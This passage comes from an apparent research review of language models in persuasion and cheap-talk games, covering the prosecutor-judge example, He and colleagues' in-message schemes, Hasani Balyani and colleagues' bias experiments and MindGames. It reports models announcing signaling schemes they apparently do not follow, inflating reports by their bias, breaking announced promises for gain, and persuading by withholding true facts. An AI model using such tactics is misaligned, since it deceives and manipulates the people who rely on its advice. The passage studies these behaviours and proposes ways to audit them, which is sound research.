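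If the judge trusts the announcement, she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts all 72. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 28 innocent ones the prosecutor cleared, or 58% of cases. If she had ignored him and acquitted everyone, she would have been right in 70%.

The prosecutor gets 72 convictions, although 60 is the most a committed sender can get from a rational judge. The judge applied Bayes' rule correctly, but to an announced scheme that the prosecutor did not follow. An unusually high payoff for the sender can therefore be a sign that the sender departed from its announced scheme or that the receiver is bad at probability.

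One case can't expose the prosecutor, because he may call an innocent defendant guilty under either rate. An auditor has to count. If p₀ is the announced rate and p₁ the actual one, the number of innocent cases the auditor needs is roughly

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The constants are for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With p₀ = 3/7 and p₁ = 0.6, the test needs about 65 innocent cases, or about 93 cases in all. An auditor who never learns the true states can still compare the overall share of "guilty" messages, 72%, with the 60% that the announcement implies, which takes about 125 cases. Smaller deviations take many more cases to detect. A prosecutor who lied in half of the innocent cases would lower a trusting judge's accuracy by five percentage points, and the auditor would need about 380 innocent cases to detect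 it.

Collecting 380 cases from a language model means running one prompt 380 times. Yet none of the experiments in the table compares a model's message frequencies with a scheme the model announced. In the grading game and the letters, code draws the message. The models in Cheng and You's game and the sales game don't announce a scheme. The models in He and colleagues' study do, but the researchers count only how often the listener accepts.

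### A scheme inside the message

He and colleagues object that earlier work, including Li and colleagues' letters, puts the scheme in the receiver's prompt, which never happens in a real conversation. In He and colleagues' setup, the persuader must explain the scheme and use it in a single message.

The scheme takes the form of a story about the speaker. In one example, a car seller tells the buyer to assume that, if the car is bad, there is an 80% chance that he is a liar and that he is otherwise honest. An honest seller reports the car's true quality and a dishonest one says whatever will persuade the buyer, so the buyer can infer that a bad car gets a good report 80% of the time. The rest of the message gives background, describes what the seller has seen, and explains the calculation that leads to the conclusion that accepting is worthwhile.

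The scenarios come from an existing collection of everyday persuasion problems, and the language model DeepSeek-V3 added the numbers. In one, Alice wants her neighbor Bob to try vertical farming, which has a 0.8 probability of working. If he tries it, he gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it doesn't. With no further information, his expected payoff from trying it is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he should refuse. Alice's scheme always gives the favorable signal if the method would work, and gives it 30% of the time if it would not. After a favorable signal, the probability of success rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.93, and Bob's expected payoff from trying it rises to about 0.58.

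He and colleagues tested two styles of message. The semi-formal version showed this arithmetic with an explanation, and the fully natural version gave the same reasoning in ordinary prose, with no calculations allowed. In half the experiments the persuader received the numbers, and in the other half it had to infer them from the story. Of the two baseline persuaders, the "naive" one saw only the story, while the "strong" one could also draw on standard persuasive appeals or other strategic ideas, such as Nash equilibrium. Eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, tried to persuade five models on 100 test cases per setting.

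| Method | Average success, numbers supplied | Average success, numbers inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal | 82% | 82% |
| Fully natural | 77% | 92% |
| Naive baseline | 59% | 79% |
| Strong baseline | 60% | 80% |

The Bayesian methods lead the baselines by the most when the persuader has the numbers, but that comparison favors them. Under its printed prompt, the ordinary persuader may not mention any benefit of the proposal or drawback of the alternative, and it is given no numbers. The semi-formal persuader is under the same ban but can present a calculation that ends in a positive payoff. When neither side has the numbers, the semi-formal method beats the baselines by only two or three points, while the fully natural method still leads by 12 or 13.

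In a further experiment that bears more directly on commitment, He et al. deleted parts of DeepSeek-V3.1's messages and tested them again. Deleting the announced scheme lowered the success rate from 98% to 95% in the semi-formal version and from 83% to 78% in the natural one. Deleting the updated probability and the payoff calculation from the semi-formal messages lowered it more, from 98% to 88%. So most of the persuasion remains without the announcement, which is supposed to make it work.

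The persuaders also probably didn't follow any scheme. The printed prompt tells the model that it is a sender who always uses the optimal strategy and that it should not reveal the state. But the printed setup for the farming scenario doesn't include the actual state, so Alice has nothing to condition her signal on. The 30% rate isn't optimal either, because Alice could give the favorable signal in 80% of the cases where the method would fail and Bob would still break even.

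If Alice kept to the 30% rate, she would give the favorable signal 86% of the time, and a rational Bob would refuse the other 14% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.1's semi-formal messages succeeded 98% of the time. The comparison is rough because the numbers vary between scenarios, but it suggests that listeners received the favorable signal more often than the schemes allowed. If Alice gave the favorable signal every time, Bob would learn nothing from it, and he would still lose 0.2 on average by accepting.

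The listeners did not seem to consider this. After instruction in Bayesian persuasion, GPT-5 accepted only 4% of DeepSeek-V3.1's naive appeals, which is sensible when accepting has a negative expected payoff. It accepted 99% of the semi-formal messages. The instruction may have encouraged it to accept them, because it includes the recommendation-letter example and states that the company does best by following the adviser's recommendation. But GPT-5 without the instruction accepted 98% of the semi-formal messages, compared with 61% of the naive appeals.

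Small models could learn to write such messages. He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 1,700 successful examples per setting from DeepSeek-V3.1. When the numbers were supplied, training raised the success rate of semi-formal messages from 51% to 95% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 90% to 98% for the 4-billion-parameter model. When the smaller model had to infer the numbers, its success rate rose only from 76% to 78% with semi-formal messages and from 90% to 93% with natural ones. An example counted as successful if the listener accepted, so the training rewarded convincing accounts of a scheme, whether or not they were accurate.

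The human evidence is more limited. Twenty-five volunteers with backgrounds in AI research compared pairs of messages and chose the better one on five qualities. None had to decide whether to accept an offer. The volunteers preferred the two Bayesian versions 398 times and the baselines 227 times, but the first count includes comparisons between the two Bayesian versions, where one of them had to win. If the volunteers judged every pairing equally often, the score against the baselines alone is about 273 to 227. The Bayesian messages won on persuasiveness by about 61 to 39 but lost on emotional resonance and fluency.

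Several volunteers admitted they hadn't carefully checked the calculations in the semi-formal messages but found them reasonable anyway, "like a teacher working through a problem on the blackboard." The numbers made the messages look authoritative to people who did not use them to update their beliefs.

### Commitment or cheap talk

A self-description that nobody checks is cheap talk. A prosecutor who says "guilty" in every case could still claim to lie in only 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent, so the claim gives the judge no reason to convict. He et al. nearly concede this when they call their method "a one-turn rhetorical tactic" and distinguish it from a repeated game with verification.

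The announcement could still carry some information, and partly bind the model, if training has made the model less likely to lie about itself than about the state. To test this, a researcher would have to give the model a state, let it announce a lying rate, and compare that rate with how often it lies.

In one respect, commitment should be easier for a language model than for a human prosecutor. As long as its weights, prompt and sampling settings stay the same, the model sends each message in each state with a fixed probability, so it will follow the same signaling scheme in the next thousand runs. But the scheme it announces may differ from the one it follows, because the model may describe its own rates inaccurately or be unable to send a message with probability 3/7 when prompted to. An operator could instead measure the frequencies and publish them. The receiver would then only have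 to trust that the operator hadn't changed the prompt since.

### Reputation in place of a promise

When the same players meet repeatedly, the receiver can learn the sender's scheme from experience. In the persuasion game in *GLEE*, a seller knows whether a product is good and chooses whether to recommend it to a buyer who knows only the probability p that it is good. The price is 1, which the seller earns on every sale. The product is worth v to the buyer if it is good and nothing if it is bad.

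Played once, this is a cheap-talk game in which no message carries information. If the seller could commit, he would recommend every good product and a fraction

q = p(v − 1) / (1 − p)

of the bad ones, or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. With p = 1/3 and v = 2 this is 1/2, the same answer as in the grading game. Shapira and colleagues point to theoretical work by Best and Quigley in which repetition does the job of commitment. A seller who recommends too many bad products acquires a bad record, and later buyers stop listening.

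Tao Lin (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Information Design*, uses an example to show how far a record can replace a promise. A professor recommends students to a recruiter. One student in five is suitable, and the recruiter hires a student whose chance of being suitable is at least one half. If the professor could commit to a scheme, he or she would recommend all the suitable students and a quarter of the others, and 40% of students would be hired.

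Now suppose the professor makes no commitment, and the recruiter hires the students he recommends as long as at least half of those he has recommended so far turned out to be suitable. He is honest about the first 60 students, and she hires 12. He then recommends the next 20 regardless of quality, and she hires them all, although only four are suitable. He has now placed 32 of the 80 students, or 40%, and exactly half of those 32 were suitable. He never used the optimal scheme, but his record over the 80 students looks the same as if he had.

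Lin shows that a sender can always get close to the committed payoff from a receiver who learns well enough over time, by using the optimal scheme until she has learned to follow it. Against some common learning rules, the sender can do even better in some games by being honest first and exploiting the receiver's trust later. A stricter learning rule prevents this because it guarantees that the receiver could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of her actions with another.

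Short games weaken reputation, because in the last round the seller has no future sales to protect. If the buyer needs persuading and both players know the game ends after 20 rounds, rational players reason backward from the end and expect no informative messages in any round. Reputation can work in such a game only if buyers think some sellers are honest by nature, or if the players don't reason that far ahead.

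Shapira and colleagues collected about 13,500 persuasion games between 13 models from 2024 and early 2025. They tracked the share of good products that buyers bought and the share of bad products that buyers turned down. Both were highest when the seller knew the buyer's valuation, the buyer was a repeat buyer, and the seller could send only a yes-or-no recommendation. When the seller could write free text instead, the share of good products bought fell by about 14 percentage points and the share of bad products turned down fell by about 13. With a series of one-time buyers, who saw only summary statistics about earlier rounds, free text lowered the two shares by 19 and 22 points.

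Shapira and colleagues suggest that free text adds noise where consistent behavior would be enough to build trust. A related explanation is that buyers can't easily keep a record of prose, because a paragraph of qualified praise for a bad product is harder to count against the seller than a false "yes".

Their main analysis does not compare how often sellers recommended bad products with the optimal rate q, though the yes-or-no games would make that easy. Such a comparison should exclude games in which a buyer with no information expects at least to break even, because q is 1 in those games and a seller who recommends everything is already playing the optimal scheme. The benchmark combines three values of p with five of v, and nine of the 15 combinations fall into this group.

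Human sellers earned more than any of the models. On a scale that sets Gemini 1.5 Flash at zero, humans scored 20.5 and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 6.3. However, the humans played only against models, and we can't tell from earnings whether a seller built trust or exploited gullible buyers.

The hotel games instead use scripted senders and human or model receivers, so they don't test how a model behaves as a sender. In each of ten rounds, the script has seven reviews of a hotel with their scores, and shows the receiver one review. A hotel counts as good if its average score is at least 8 out of 10, and about half of the hotels are good. The script earns a point if the receiver goes to the hotel, and the receiver earns a point for going to a good hotel or staying away from a bad one.

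Of the six scripts, the one that always showed the best review earned the most, against both people and models. It beat an honest script that showed the best review of a good hotel and the worst review of a bad one. The payoffs are a simpler explanation for this result than the idea that reputation hardly matters. When half of the hotels are good and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad for the receiver, a receiver with no information is indifferent between going to the hotel and staying home, so even a fully committed sender would do best to recommend every hotel.

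The human receivers' decisions depended on whether earlier reviews had misled them. Reputation can restrain a sender only if receivers respond this way. Shapira and colleagues trained programs to predict the human choices, using simulated games in which a language model played the receiver. The predictions got worse when the language model was given only the last one or two rounds.

### Human senders who could go back on their word

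The most direct test of whether an announcement binds is an experiment with human subjects by Fréchette and colleagues, published in *Econometrica* in 2022. A computer drew a ball from an urn with two blue balls and one red. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the guess was red. The sender first chose the probability of each message for each color, and the receiver saw these probabilities. The sender then learned the color and could secretly change the probabilities for it. The message came from the announced scheme with probability ρ and otherwise from the revised one. Both players knew ρ, which was 0.2, 0.8 or 1. When ρ was 1, the sender had no opportunity to revise.

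A sender who expects to cheat should announce a more honest scheme to compensate. Suppose the courtroom prosecutor is bound 80% of the time and says "guilty" whenever he is free. To keep the overall rate of false reports at 3/7, he needs to announce a rate x that satisfies 0.8x + 0.2 = 3/7, so x is 2/7. The cheating prosecutor from the earlier example, who announced 3/7 and used 0.6, behaves like one who is bound 70% of the time. If that prosecutor instead announced a rate of about 0.18, a judge who knew how often he was bound would do no worse by listening to him than by ignoring him. An imperfect commitment can therefore still support persuasion if the receiver knows how often it binds.

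The students often departed from their announced schemes when they had the chance. Fréchette and colleagues measured how informative a scheme was by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. When senders could lie and ρ was 0.8, the correlation fell from 0.43 for the announced schemes to 0.02 for the revised ones, in which most senders said "red" whatever the color. When the computer allowed only true messages or silence, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.99, as senders who had promised to conceal some red balls revealed them instead.

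Receivers anticipated this. When a "red" message made red more likely than not under the announced scheme, they guessed red about 40 percentage points more often if the scheme always applied than if it applied a fifth of the time. The language models acting as receivers in the study by He and colleagues showed no such caution toward schemes that never applied.

Many students also failed to use commitment when they had it. Fréchette and colleagues sorted the senders' strategies at ρ = 0.8 into four groups. Among senders who could lie, 46% of strategies were close to the theoretical optimum, which is to make a partly informative announcement and then cheat. Another 30% announced that they would say "red" every time and then did so, which gave receivers no reason to listen. Among senders who could only conceal, 33% of strategies disclosed nearly everything at both stages. Fréchette and colleagues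 call this commitment blindness, because these senders choose the strategy that would be best if they could not commit.

An aversion to lying partly explains why the rules mattered even with full commitment. In theory, the correlation should then be 0.50 whether or not senders can lie. In the experiment, it was 0.34 when they could lie and 0.77 when they could not. An aversion to lying can't explain the low figure, since it would have made the senders who could lie more informative.

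This two-stage design would suit language models well because a researcher can rerun a model from the same announcement in both states and recover its whole strategy. The human experiment recorded a sender's revised settings only for the color the computer had drawn. Commitment blindness would appear in the announcement itself, though o3's choice of 0.499 in the grading game suggests that strong reasoning models don't have it. Cheating would appear as a jump in false reports once the model knows the state. If a model announced a rate of one half and kept to it when it was free to lie every time, that would be evidence that the announcement binds it.

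## Vague messages when talk is free and unverifiable

The courtroom prosecutor can't tell the judge anything useful by talk alone, because he wants a conviction whatever the truth is. Many senders are less one-sided. A builder who inspects a house may want the owner to pay for somewhat more work than it needs, but not to rebuild a sound house. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk between two such people can carry information, provided the messages are vague. In the simplest version of their game, a short calculation gives the exact degree of vagueness, which researchers can compare with that of a language model's messages.

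### Why exact numbers fail

The state ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, also between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is (a − ω)², so she wants to match the state. The sender's loss is (a − ω − b)², so he wants her to overshoot the state by b, called his bias. Both players know b. The receiver's best action is the average of the states in which the sender would have sent the message she got.

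Suppose the sender reports exact numbers. If the receiver believes them, he gains by reporting ω + b. If she anticipates this and subtracts b, he gains by reporting ω + 2b, and each further correction leads him to exaggerate more. Messages are stable only if each one covers a range of states, so that the sender can exaggerate only by claiming a higher range, which would overstate the state by more than he wants.

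Let the messages divide the line from 0 to 1 into N intervals with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, and so on up to t_N = 1. When the receiver hears which interval the state is in, she chooses the midpoint. A sender whose state is exactly at the boundary tⱼ must be indifferent between the messages on either side, since otherwise senders with states very close to his would also want to switch. With squared losses, he is indifferent when his ideal action, tⱼ + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

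tⱼ + b = ½ × [(tⱼ₋₁ + tⱼ)/2 + (tⱼ + tⱼ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the first has length ℓ, the lengths add up to

Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that meets this condition is the most intervals an equilibrium can have, which is 7 when b = 0.01. When b is 0.25 or more, even two intervals are impossible, so the only equilibrium is babbling.

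If b = 0.12, two intervals are allowed because 2bN(N − 1) is 0.48, which is below 1, but three are not because it is 1.44. The first interval has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the sender can say only that the state is in [0, 0.26] or in [0.26, 1], and the receiver responds with 0.13 or 0.63. When the state is 0.2, the sender wants an action of 0.32 but still sends the low message, because 0.13 is closer to 0.32 than 0.63 is.

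The receiver's average squared error within an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and her average across both intervals is about 0.035. Her errors average out to zero, so the sender's loss is 0.035 plus b², or about 0.050. If she knew ω exactly, his loss would be only b², or about 0.014. Vagueness therefore hurts both players. A sender who could commit to reporting the exact state would do so and be better off. Without commitment, his promise to do so isn't credible, because in almost every state he would rather she believed a higher number.

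Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling, so a sender who conveys less than the most informative equilibrium allows may be playing one of those. A sender who conveys more isn't playing any equilibrium. This is over-revelation, which experimental economists usually call overcommunication.

### State plus bias

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender at five levels of bias. The neutral prompt gave the state to six decimal places, the bias and both payoff formulas, and asked for one short message with no explanation. A second prompt told the model to maximize its own payoff, and a third told it that accurate and honest communication is important. Every combination of model, bias and prompt used the same 200 states. Including two follow-up experiments, the study made 39,569 model calls.

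The receiver was a statistical procedure, not a person or model. For each set of messages, it learned to predict the state from the message, and its predictions served as the receiver's actions. To measure information, the researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal slices. Their measure is 1 if the receiver can always tell which slice the state is in and 0 if the messages carry no information about the state.

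| Bias | Most intervals possible | Information in equilibrium | Information in models' messages | Sender's loss in equilibrium | Models' median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.0327 | 0.0075 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.0496 | 0.0163 |

The information figures leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Whenever the bias was above zero, the other models conveyed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium. They did so by announcing the state plus their bias (ω + b). With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum.

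Prompting for honesty rather than payoff made almost no difference. The 99.5% figure combines reports from all three prompts, so nearly all the reports under the honesty prompt must have been inflated too, at least at that bias.

Information fell as the bias rose, as the theory predicts, but part of the fall may not be strategic. A sender that adds 0.12 to the state and keeps its reports between 0 and 1 has to announce 1 in every state above 0.88. That alone would lower the measure to about 0.96.

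### Telling the models how many intervals to use

None of the models used the equilibrium intervals on its own, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested whether they could with a hint. The new prompt included the fact that equilibrium takes the form of intervals and the correct number of intervals, but the model still had to work out the boundaries.

The first analysis of these messages reached the opposite of the correct conclusion. To simulate the receiver, it took the first number in each message and fitted a single straight line from those numbers to the states. This worked well when every message was a bare number, but with the hint a model might write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in the next. The analysis then put 7 and 0.51 on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 gave the exact boundaries of the seven-interval equilibrium in 80% of its messages,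 but the analysis scored it as a sender with two intervals and an information level of 0.17, compared with 0.53 at equilibrium.

The formula for counting intervals had a separate fault. It applied a penalty of 5.3 for each additional interval, although the total variation to be explained was only about 17. Two intervals already account for three quarters of that variation, so a third could explain at most about 4 more, which is less than the penalty. The formula therefore could not return more than two intervals for any sender.

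The researchers corrected both. Once the procedure treated intervals, labels and single numbers separately, it measured six intervals and an information level of 0.54 in GPT-5.5's messages. They also added a check that involves no fitting. A program searches each message for an interval and tests whether its boundaries are within 0.005 of correct ones and whether it contains the true state. This check is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how a receiver would read the message.

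In the second follow-up, the prompt specified two intervals too many. No equilibrium with that many intervals exists at any of the biases tested. For example, at a bias of 0.12 the prompt asked for four intervals, which gives the first one a length of −0.47 under the formula. A model that does the calculation could notice the problem, while one that merely fills in a pattern would answer anyway. The table gives the share of messages that stated an interval from the true equilibrium, across the four positive biases.

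| Model | Told the correct number | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first four are reasoning models and the last four are not, and the two groups' results did not overlap. Hasani Balyani and colleagues added the reasoning models after registering their plan, so they had not predicted this split, but it is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

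Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the impossible number and stated the true intervals, which is good evidence that it was calculating. GPT-5.5 usually complied with labels such as "Interval 9", but it may still have been able to calculate, since a model can follow an instruction it has found to be wrong. The reasoning models also reasoned two to three times as long over the impossible number as over the correct one, so they were probably doing more than filling in a template.

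Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can work out how to coarsen their messages into intervals when asked, but don't choose to do so. The capability shown is fairly narrow, because the prompt supplied the form of the answer and the number of intervals, and the remaining formula is standard textbook material that the models may have seen in training. No model showed the separate skill of recognizing that the game calls for intervals in the first place.

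Misunderstanding the payoffs doesn't explain why the models showed no propensity to coarsen their messages. When the researchers asked for each player's preferred action, the reasoning models got both right in 41 of 45 cases. The other models did so in 39 of 60, but Llama made most of the errors. Without it, they got both right in about 38 of 45. However, even a model that cared only about its own payoff had no reason to coarsen its messages in this game, which is a problem for the propensity claim.

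### Why revealing everything does not show honesty

The receiver in this experiment learns each sender's habits from messages paired with the true states. If a model always adds 0.12 to the state, the receiver subtracts 0.12 and recovers it. The model's loss is then b², the same as if it had reported the state honestly. Its loss would be more than three times as large if it used the equilibrium intervals instead. The hint did raise the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias.

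The next table compares this calibrated receiver with one who takes every message at face value, using a bias of 0.12. It omits the small effect of the ceiling at 1.

| Message | Trusting receiver: sender's loss | Trusting receiver: her loss | Calibrated receiver: sender's loss | Calibrated receiver: her loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| The state plus 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0 |
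| The equilibrium interval | 0.050 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The prompt doesn't describe how the receiver interprets messages. A selfish sender who thought the receiver might be either calibrated or trusting would add the bias, because this does him no harm if she is calibrated and gets him exactly what he wants if she is trusting. The models did this, so their failure to coarsen is compatible with pure self-interest and isn't evidence of honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits the sender, and that they would test this next.

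The messages don't look honest when taken literally either. If the state is 0.5 and the model reports it as 0.62, the report is false, though it is more informative than the true message "between 0.26 and 1". However, the models mostly sent bare numbers, and "0.62" might mean either "the state is 0.62" or "choose 0.62", which is a self-serving recommendation and not a false statement. Requiring the model to write a full sentence about the state would remove the ambiguity.

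An inflated number matters less if the receiver can correct for it. The statistical receiver could do so because it had a large set of past messages, each paired with the true state. A homeowner with one estimate from one builder has no such data, and may not know that he inflates at all. If she trusts an estimate that is 0.12 too high, she loses 0.014, which is still less than the 0.035 she would lose on average with the truthful but vague message.

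A small change to the prompt would separate an honest model from a strategic one. Suppose the prompt says that the receiver will subtract 0.12 from any number she gets. A sender who wants the highest payoff should now report ω + 0.24. A sender who wants to report the true number should report ω, even though the receiver will then choose an action that is too low for both of them. A sender who wants her to infer the correct state would report ω + 0.12.

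Other recent cheap-talk experiments test language models' honesty more directly, but about their intended actions rather than a hidden state. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the players announce their actions publicly, and the model then chooses its real action in private. The researchers tested every possible combination of announcements and found that frontier models easily broke their promises out of self-interest. They sorted the lies by whom they helped and harmed, and divided the number of each kind by the number of opportunities for it, so that a model wouldn't look honest just because a game gave it no chance to gain by lying.

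*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes a similar precaution. Its models can write freely to the other player before a game in which each player has two choices, and a misreported intention counts as deception only if it could earn the model more points. Likewise, a cheap-talk benchmark should count a model's failure to be vague as restraint only in games where vagueness would earn the model more points. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) and *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also let models exchange messages before they act, but they test whether talking makes the models' play steadier.

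### Human senders add their bias too

People also reveal more in this game than equilibrium allows. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, working paper 2003, journal version 2006) tested students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted her to choose the state plus d, with d between 0.5 and 4. Nobody met the same partner twice, so reputation played no part.

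| d | State and message: predicted correlation | Actual | State and action: predicted correlation | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium. Except at the smallest d, the students' messages carried more information than predicted. Receivers' decisions reflected only part of this information because receivers interpreted the messages differently from one another. At the two middle levels of d, their actions followed the state slightly less closely than the theory predicts.

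When d was 4, babbling was the only equilibrium, and a receiver who ignored every message and chose 5 would have averaged 71.6 points. The students averaged 65.8. Although the messages contained useful information, the students did worse than if they had ignored them, because they did not correct for the exaggeration as well as a fitted procedure would have.

In one session, 32 students played 31 rounds with d = 4, and Cai and Wang classified them by how they behaved as senders. Two told the truth, eight added 4 to the state or said 9 if the sum was higher, and ten said 9 every time. Four came close to the best response to the receivers' actual behavior, and eight fitted no type. The students' behavior showed no clear trend over the session. Against these receivers, a truthful sender could expect 22.8 points a round, one who added 4 could expect 46.1, and the best response would have earned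 50.3. Adding the bias, as the language models also did, therefore earned more than telling the truth when the receivers were human.

Economists have suggested two main explanations for human over-revelation. Lafky, Lai and Lim discuss level-k models, in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The lowest type of sender tells the truth, and the lowest type of receiver believes it. A sender one step up assumes that he faces such a receiver and adds his bias to the message. Each further step makes the messages less informative, but some information remains. On this account, people over-reveal because they stop reasoning early, whether or not they care about honesty.

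The second explanation is that people dislike lying. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009), false statements reduce the sender's payoff, which leads to inflated language that receivers can partly decode. A simple case shows how large the inflation should be. Suppose that a false report adds k times the square of the lie to the sender's loss, and that the receiver subtracts the usual inflation, c. Exaggerating slightly more reduces his loss from her action at a rate of 2b and increases his loss from lying at a rate of 2kc. Away from the ends of the range, these rates are equal when c = b/k.

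Applied to language models, this would produce an inflation of exactly b only if k happened to be 1. The level-k account, in which the sender takes one step of reasoning about a trusting receiver, predicts exactly b at every level of bias without that coincidence. It therefore fits the models' numbers better, though it describes only their output, not what happens inside them.

It is hard to be vague with a number, but the message format alone probably doesn't explain the language models' over-revelation, since they could have written anything. *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) compared numbers with free text among 74 participants, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh. Some senders chose a number on a slider, while others could type anything. The researchers expected free text to bring play closer to equilibrium, but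 the correlation between the state and the receiver's action was 0.64 with text and 0.47 with numbers. Most of the extra earnings from text went to senders in the games where theory allows only babbling.

### Senders that learn the game from scratch

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, studied senders that had longer than the students or the language models to adapt to how receivers responded. They simulated two simple learning programs, a sender and a receiver, that started with no language. The sender kept a table estimating how well each message worked in each of six states, and the receiver kept a similar table estimating how well each action worked after each message. Both usually picked the option with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another, and updated the estimate after each round. They experimented less over time. The study ran 1,000 simulations at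 each of 101 levels of bias, and most runs settled into an equilibrium within a million rounds.

These senders learned to send vaguer messages, and at biases between 0.1 and 0.3 they ended up in either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Below 0.1, a fully informative equilibrium exists, but the programs reached it only when the bias was almost zero, and otherwise conveyed less than they could have. Programs with no knowledge of language or game theory thus came closer to the theory's predictions than GPT-5.5 did without a hint. The difference is that the programs were rewarded over many rounds against a receiver that was also adapting, while each language model wrote a single message and never saw the result.

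Learning doesn't always lead to coarse intervals, however. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) pairs a similar learning sender with a receiver who always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally. It proves that, unless the bias is very small, the sender almost never settles into any equilibrium. The sender also never entirely stops experimenting, which disrupts any pattern of messages that might otherwise have become stable.

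In their simulations, with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender pools the highest states under one or more shared messages. Below a cutoff, it reveals the state almost fully, but the meanings of its messages keep changing. In each state, the sender learns to use the message for a slightly higher state, and the receiver adjusts. The message that used to mean the lowest state is eventually sent only in random experiments. The receiver then treats it as uninformative and chooses an action near the middle, so the sender starts using it in middling states and the cycle repeats. Both players do better on average than in the most informative equilibrium.

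The language models added the bias to the state, which looks like the first step of this cycle. In the next step, receivers would learn to subtract the bias and senders would respond by adding more. People sometimes continue in this way. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders with private interests competed for one receiver's attention. Exaggeration grew over time, and communication began to break down. The models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study had no chance to escalate like this, because each message they sent was a separate game with no feedback.

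## Choosing which true facts to reveal

In a cheap-talk game, the sender can inflate a number, but if every stated fact has to be true, the sender can only choose which facts to mention. Moore, Cooper and colleagues built a game called MindGames around this choice in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). They use "planning theory of mind" to mean working out what another person knows and wants, and using that to change what the person does.

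### A game won by withholding

A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, A, B and C, on a topic such as AI policy, settlements on the Moon or a school lunch menu. Each proposal raises, lowers or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. For AI policy, these are safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine facts and the target knows five. The persuader has eight messages of up to 300 characters to get the target to choose a particular proposal.

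The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. It gives a proposal a point for each known effect that suits it, subtracts a point for each one that doesn't, and counts unknown effects as zero.

In Moore and colleagues' example, the persuader wants A and the target starts out preferring C. The target dislikes development speed and likes public trust, but doesn't know that A slows development, that C speeds it up, or that B both slows development and raises public trust. The table below fills in the other five facts in one way that fits the example, assuming that the target doesn't care about safety and knows that C raises public trust and that A leaves it unchanged.

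| Facts the target has | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also: A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also: C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also: B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by revealing the missing facts about A and C and keeping quiet about B. Praising A alone produces a tie, which the target settles by keeping its earlier choice. If the persuader reveals everything, the target chooses B. Moore and colleagues used a program to generate 10,000 games with this structure and drew 100 of them for the experiment.

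In this example, persuasion moves the target from C, which is worth 0 to it given all the facts, to A, which is worth 1. But B is worth 2, so the target gets one point less than it would have if the persuader had left nothing out.

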